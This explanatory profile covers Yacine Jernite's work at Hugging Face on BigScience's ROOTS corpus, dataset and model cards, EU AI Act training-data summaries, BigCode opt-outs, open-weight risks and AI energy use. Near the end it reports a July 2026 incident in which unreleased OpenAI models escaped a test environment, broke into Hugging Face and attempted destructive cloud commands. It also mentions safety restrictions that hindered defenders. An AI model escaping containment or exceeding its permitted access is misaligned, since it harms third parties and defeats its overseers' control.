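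None of this would work if the library had put the transcripts online for anyone to download, because it would not know who had copies and would have no contract obliging them to delete anything. Copies of a withdrawn dataset can circulate for years. The scheme therefore rules out letting people copy datasets freely, which was how many machine learning researchers shared their data.

The request would also not affect a model that the laboratory had already trained, which might have memorized parts of the conversation. Similarly, the paper's attached draft contract between hosts and providers says that if one side ends the agreement, the host must stop using the data within 14 days and then delete it, but this does not affect finished work derived from the data. The contract defines derived work as any artifact created using the data, which would seem to include a trained model.

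### How BigScience built ROOTS

ROOTS contains 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets. About 62% of it came from sources that participants chose and documented, and 38% from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of text from Common Crawl.

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how BigScience chose its languages. The organizers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they expanded the list from Swahili to the wider Niger-Congo family, and from Hindi and Urdu to a larger group of Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to choose sources and guide the processing.

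Volunteers then held hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and listed 252 sources. Participants also proposed websites from regions that the list covered poorly, and the team extracted these sites' pages from old Common Crawl snapshots. Most of the code came from GitHub, where a processing bug limited the selection to code under GPL licences.

The team added OSCAR because without it they were missing about a third of the text they needed to make the best use of their computing time. They also wanted to compare BLOOM with earlier models, which had relied heavily on web crawls.

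Much of a web crawl is spam or machine-generated text, so the team scored each document on several signs of this, including repetition. For example, the text "ok_ok_good_ok" has 11 runs of three characters, nine of them different. A program takes the square root of nine, which is three, and counts how often the three most common runs appear. They appear five times in total, so the repetition score is 5/11, or about 45%. The program drops documents that score above a cutoff.

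Native speakers set the filter cutoffs for their languages. The full set of filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. Speakers also wrote the lists of words used to detect pornographic spam, with instructions to leave out insults and any words for race or sexual orientation. An earlier corpus had been filtered with a cruder list, and this also removed text by and about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English.

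To protect privacy, the team searched the OSCAR text for patterns that look like phone numbers, card numbers, email addresses, social media handles and internet addresses, and redacted the matches. In "Call Awa Diop on 77 555 01 23", this method would redact the number but leave the name.

Volunteers had built a more thorough tool that looked for names in over 100 languages, partly by translating each sentence and checking whether it found the same names in the translation. The team did not use it on ROOTS because the corpus was too large, they could not fully assess how the changes would affect the model, and their time on the supercomputer was limited. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that the redaction was far from complete.

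### The plan and the practice

BigScience had to train BLOOM before it had fully established the international organization. Ideally, the governance group would have settled the rules before anyone looked for sources. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so the groups worked in parallel.

The team carried out some parts of the plan. They asked certain providers for explicit permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of scientific papers. They also kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing, so they could trace each text and treat it according to its own terms.

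They also released the corpus in parts. After considering licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original holders, they judged they could distribute 223 of the 498 datasets. Users first had to commit to BigScience's ethical charter, and researchers could apply to join projects studying the full corpus. The commitment made access more restrictive than an ordinary download, but it was weaker than the contracts in the proposal, which banned passing on copies and provided for regular updates.

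*The ROOTS Search Tool*, a 2023 paper Jernite wrote with Piktus, Akiki and other colleagues, introduced a search engine for the entire corpus. The search engine helps with a practical difficulty in the proposal, since people can hardly ask for the removal of text they don't know is there.

The web crawl was the biggest departure from the plan, because the team could not realistically identify everyone who had written the pages and ask for consent. The 38% figure understates how much of ROOTS came from crawling, because the chosen sources included websites that participants had proposed and WuDao, a corpus of Chinese web text that supplied a significant part of the Chinese data.

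### Removal, contracts and small languages

Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that removing data conflicts with reproducible research. Everyone who downloads a popular dataset from the Linguistic Data Consortium gets the same version, so researchers can compare their results fairly. Under the proposed scheme, two laboratories that requested the same corpus a year apart might get different texts.

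Removing one radio conversation from 1.6 terabytes would make a negligible difference. But if a newspaper that had supplied much of the text in a small language withdrew, nobody could properly repeat the earlier experiments in that language. Hosts could publish a list of what they had removed, but keeping the old version for checking would defeat the purpose of removal.

Cost is a more serious obstacle, in part because BigScience could pay only for computing. It never became a legal entity, which made it easier for volunteers to join without formal approval from their employers but left no money for wages or licence fees. Jernite and colleagues call the legal agreements one of their most difficult hurdles. Even at one working day per agreement, one person would have needed about a year to cover the 252 sources from the hackathons, not counting the web crawl.

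The draft contract has problems. It bars both sides from charging fees, which fits poorly with the value of just rewards. The paper suggests that providers could receive processed versions of their data in return, which may help an archive but not the people recorded on its tapes. The contract also calls the provider's permission irrevocable, yet lets either side end the agreement with 60 days' notice. The draft was labelled version 0.1, and a real organization would have had to settle these points.

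ROOTS covered languages very unevenly, despite the attention to inclusion. English made up 30% of the corpus, Simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. Nearly half of its natural languages, 22 in all, were from the Niger-Congo and Mande families of Africa, but together they had only about 0.43 gigabytes of text, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Tumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, had 170 kilobytes, about as much as a short novel.

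Much of this gap reflects how little digital text exists in these languages. The team's caution may have added to it, since they took OSCAR text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had set the filters, and none of these was from either African family. The rule was sensible because earlier researchers had found that multilingual corpora made without speakers of the languages often contained text quite different from what their creators intended.

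### What later projects did instead

BLOOM compared fairly well with commercial models on openness. In October 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, gave BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, 53 points out of 100, the second-highest score among ten models. The index was not entirely independent, because one of its lead authors, Rishi Bommasani, had co-written the data governance paper.

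More recent projects have mostly tried to avoid individual agreements. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025, contains eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under open licences. They did not have to negotiate with every provider, and others can copy the dataset freely, but it leaves out most modern books and journalism.

Hugging Face itself went back to using text from web crawls. Its FineWeb2 corpus, the subject of a 2025 paper, covers more than 1,000 languages, far more than ROOTS. But the corpus is free to download, and Hugging Face cannot make people delete their copies.

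The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025, also used web text, but they left out pages from sites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away. They applied these requests to older copies of the pages too. Website owners can therefore refuse without signing a contract, but someone like the radio caller would still have to persuade a site's owner to do so.

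## What does Jernite do and argue for as head of machine learning and society?

Jernite was still head of machine learning and society in June 2026, according to the Tech Policy Press biography, *Yacine Jernite*, and an ACLU biography gave the same title in May. Neither biography gives the team's founding date or members. Jernite's 2025 co-authors include the Hugging Face researchers Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee. Irene Solaiman, another co-author at the company, has a separate post as head of global policy, according to SCAI's *Irene Solaiman*, but Hugging Face describes its policy work as shared among researchers, engineers and lawyers rather than belonging to one department.

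Jernite, Kaffee and their colleague Giada Pistilli studied how AI systems respond to emotionally vulnerable users, according to a post on Hugging Face. Their research led to INTIMA, a benchmark that measures how models handle emotional dependence and personal boundaries.

### Cards for models and datasets

A model card or data card is a structured document that describes what a model or dataset contains, how its creators made it, and what its uses and limits are. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 while at Google, and Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face.

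Few researchers wrote such documents at first, partly because the work took time and they had little guidance. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021) describes two attempts to make the work easier, one at Hugging Face and one at GEM, a benchmark for systems that generate text. Jernite is the last of the paper's six authors.

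They first asked who would need a card. Besides the people who write cards and the people who use models, they considered anyone a model might affect, such as those whose speech or writing is in the training data. These readers may not know the technical vocabulary, so the cards had to be clear and easy to navigate.

The first data card had eight sections. The team filled one in for SNLI, a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, and asked the dataset's creators and Hugging Face staff for comments. In the revised version, the section on how the dataset was made opens with the reasons for making it, because a dataset reflects its creators' choices. The team also added a section on personal information and widened the one on limitations to include possible effects on society, good and bad.

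The people who add a dataset to Hugging Face often didn't create it and may not have all the information about it. Each section of the template therefore started with the words "More Information Needed", and anyone could fill in the gaps or correct a card later.

McMillan-Major and colleagues also saw risks in their own proposal. Cards can go out of date and mislead people. Writing them is hardest for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers. Developers may describe a harm they know about instead of fixing it.

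Almost all popular models now have model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

| What the developers provided | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
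| Fields about safety | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 106 | 21.2% |

The quality of the cards varied widely. Many had only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. This is close to the third risk that McMillan-Major and colleagues described. How much a card covered had a good deal to do with who developed the model, but almost nothing to do with the number of downloads. However, Chae and colleagues measured coverage by counting safety-related words, a method that can show whether a card mentions a subject but not whether it is informative.

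The most popular models are also unusual. An earlier survey by Liang and colleagues found model cards for only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

Jernite and eight co-authors studied Hugging Face's download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. People also shifted from downloading small models that classify text to larger ones that generate text, images or video, so the fall doesn't show that individual developers became more secretive.

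### Disclosing training data under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The aim is partly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Jernite contributed to this debate before the official form existed. In June 2024 Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), of the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, proposed a template for the summary and thanked Jernite, among others, for helping. Jernite endorsed the template about two weeks later in a signed Hugging Face blog post, *EU Training Data Transparency*. In it, Jernite argued that companies' trade secrets deserve consideration "but not an absolute deference", and that the form should be simple enough for small developers to complete.

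For web text, Jernite favoured listing the domains that supply the most pages. FineWeb, a Hugging Face corpus, has pages from about four million domains. The top 1,000 account for 13% of the pages and the top 10,000 for 28%. A list of 10,000 names is easy to publish, and outsiders can investigate the sites themselves, so the developer does not have to guess what they will want to know. The list would probably include a newspaper's site, but it leaves out the sites that supplied the other 72% of the pages, including small blogs.

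The Commission's official template, published on July 24, 2025, uses the same idea on a larger scale. Companies that crawl the web must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though the rule is lighter for small companies. For a corpus the size of FineWeb, 10% would be about 400,000 domains.

Jernite then helped explain the law to developers in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide by Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues (2025). The six authors work at Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, and they say the views are their own, not their employers'. Hugging Face's file history lists Jernite as the only contributor to the web version.

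According to the guide, the rules generally cover models that can generate text, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Models built only for scientific research are exempt. Someone who adapts an existing model becomes responsible for it only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some of the paperwork if they meet three conditions:

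- The licence lets anyone use, change and share the model.
- The weights (the trained parameters) and basic technical information are public.
- The developer does not charge for the model or make money from it in other ways.

They must still publish the training summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The exemptions do not apply to the most powerful models. The law presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is in this group.

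The licence condition makes it harder to discourage misuse. A licence that restricts how people use a model generally does not qualify, although the Commission allows narrow restrictions for safety. BLOOM's licence restricts use, so it might not qualify. Chae and colleagues want more licences to include such restrictions, because a separate acceptable-use policy is hard to enforce.

### Hugging Face's own disclosure

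Hugging Face published a summary for its SmolLM3-3B model on July 25, 2025, the day after the official template came out. The model was already available, so the company had until August 2027 to comply. In the *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the company reported training the model on about 11 trillion tokens from public datasets, along with some text generated by other AI models. It said it had used no private or user data.

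However, the summary doesn't list the top domains. Hugging Face answered "no" to the question about crawling because it had used existing datasets, though it had built one of them, FineWeb-Edu, from Common Crawl's archive of the web. The datasets are public, so a programmer could download them and count the domains, but this would be much harder for an author who wants to know whether a company used their website.

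The summary still compares well with most others. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project based at Trinity College Dublin, grades summaries from A+ to F on how transparent and how useful they are. Some of its grades as of December 2026 were:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
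| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The graders have some ties to Jernite. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, who helped develop the grading method, also worked on the 2024 template and co-wrote the 2025 guide.

Compliance has improved but is far from complete. In early 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues reported that none of the major developers had published a summary for their newer models. The AI Accountability Lab has now found 80 summaries, but could not find one for another 46 models that seemed to need one. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026.

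### BigCode and the right to opt out

One of the datasets behind SmolLM3 came from BigCode, an open project that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started in 2022 to train models that write code. BigCode collected public code in a dataset called The Stack and used it to train StarCoder, a model released in 2023. Jernite co-authored the StarCoder paper with several dozen others. According to Jernite's Hugging Face activity log, *Yacine Jernite*, Jernite also contributed to discussions about a tool for detecting personal information in code, a search tool for the training data, and The Stack itself.

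BigCode mostly chose code whose licences allow reuse with few conditions. It did not ask each programmer for permission, but programmers could enter their GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack?" and ask BigCode to remove their code from the next version of the dataset. People who downloaded The Stack had to agree to switch to new versions as they came out, which resembles the updates Jernite and colleagues had proposed for BigScience's data.

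An opt-out is much easier than negotiating with every programmer, but it treats silence as permission, and many programmers have probably never heard of The Stack. It also works only if the dataset is updated regularly. Hugging Face wrote that it had used the latest version of every dataset for SmolLM3 so that removals would carry over. But the same document gives April 3, 2024 as the last update of The Stack v2, more than a year before SmolLM3 came out. Programmers who opted out between those dates were probably too late to keep their code out of SmolLM3's training data.

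### Can anyone recall an open-weight model?

An opt-out from The Stack, like the radio caller's request, does not affect models already trained on the data. If a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model either. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block a user or replace the model with a safer version. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the old version and train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

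*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identifies this loss of control as a gap in the EU's rules, because losing control makes many standard security measures ineffective. Chae and colleagues also point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or correct later uses.

The stakes have risen as models have become better at hacking. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers in 2026. An open model with the same skills would help defenders fix flaws and attackers exploit them, and the company considers the net effect uncertain.

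Jernite's closest reply is a 2025 paper about access more generally, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues), which they wrote with six others, including the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. *Beyond Release* argues that publishing a model's weights does not by itself determine who can use it. People also need suitable hardware, technical skill and a model useful for their purpose. A beginner may find a closed model with a simple chat window easier to misuse than a huge open one that needs a rack of expensive processors.

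This is a good reason not to judge risk by release alone, but it doesn't solve the problem of recall. A well-funded attacker can pay for the processors, and the barriers tend to fall after release. Longpre and colleagues found a fivefold rise in the use of quantization, which compresses models so they run on cheaper machines. They also found that groups that compress and repackage other developers' models had become much more popular.

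Jernite has also defended openness on security grounds. They co-wrote *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity: Why Openness Matters*, which Hugging Face published on April 21, 2026. Their co-authors included Mitchell and the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, so the article represents the company's position as well as Jernite's.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in that position. Its business depends on people sharing and using open models, so stricter rules for open weights could cost it money. The company had raised $395.2 million from investors by January 2026, according to Contrary Research's *Hugging Face*. Its annual recurring revenue has passed $100 million, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). This commercial interest doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other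 sources.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the solution to a cybersecurity exercise. They took 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, noted that the models had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

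Hugging Face used language models to detect the intrusion and reconstruct it from the logs, the company explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But safety restrictions prevented the defenders from using leading American models to investigate, according to The Stack, a technology news site unrelated to BigCode's dataset of the same name. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, saw this as evidence that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for defence.

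The incident supports part of Wolf's argument. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, and the restrictions hindered people with a legitimate need. But closed developers could also solve the second problem by giving verified defenders fuller access. And OpenAI could shut down its own models once it knew what they were doing, which would have been impossible if thousands of strangers had held copies.

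### Electricity use and who pays for it

In 2023 Jernite also worked with Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University to measure how much electricity 88 AI models used in operation. Across ten tasks, they recorded the energy needed to handle 1,000 requests on the same type of processor. Sorting texts into categories took 0.002 kilowatt-hours on average, generating text took 0.047, and generating images took 2.9, about 60 times as much as generating text.

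They also compared specialized models with general-purpose ones on the same tasks. Using a small specialized model to classify 1,000 texts as positive or negative produced 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide. Using a version of BLOOM with seven billion parameters produced 4.67 grams, about 15 times as much.

Training that version of BLOOM took about 59,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and a single request to it took about 0.0001. Its use would therefore consume as much electricity as its training after roughly 590 million requests, which a popular service can receive in days or weeks.

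The models in the study are now old, and its figures do not apply directly to today's chatbots, which usually write much longer answers. Some companies have since published their own figures. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.24 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 requests.

Luccioni and Jernite wrote an article for Tech Policy Press that same month, *How Your Utility Bills Are Subsidizing Power-Hungry AI*. According to a post on Jernite's Bluesky feed, they argued that the growth of AI and data centres was raising household energy bills in the United States.

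Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills when they need new power lines and substations, because American utilities usually recover the cost of this equipment from their customers over many years. In a hypothetical example, a utility has to collect $30 million a year for equipment it built to serve a data centre. If the data centre contributes only $20 million, other customers pay the remaining $10 million, or $20 a year each if it is split among 500,000 households. Demand from data centres can also push up the market price of electricity for everyone when supply is short.

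But a new data centre can also lower other people's bills. If it paid $40 million a year in the same example, the extra $10 million could go towards the cost of the existing grid, and households would pay less. So whether households subsidize a data centre depends largely on the rates the utility and its regulator set.
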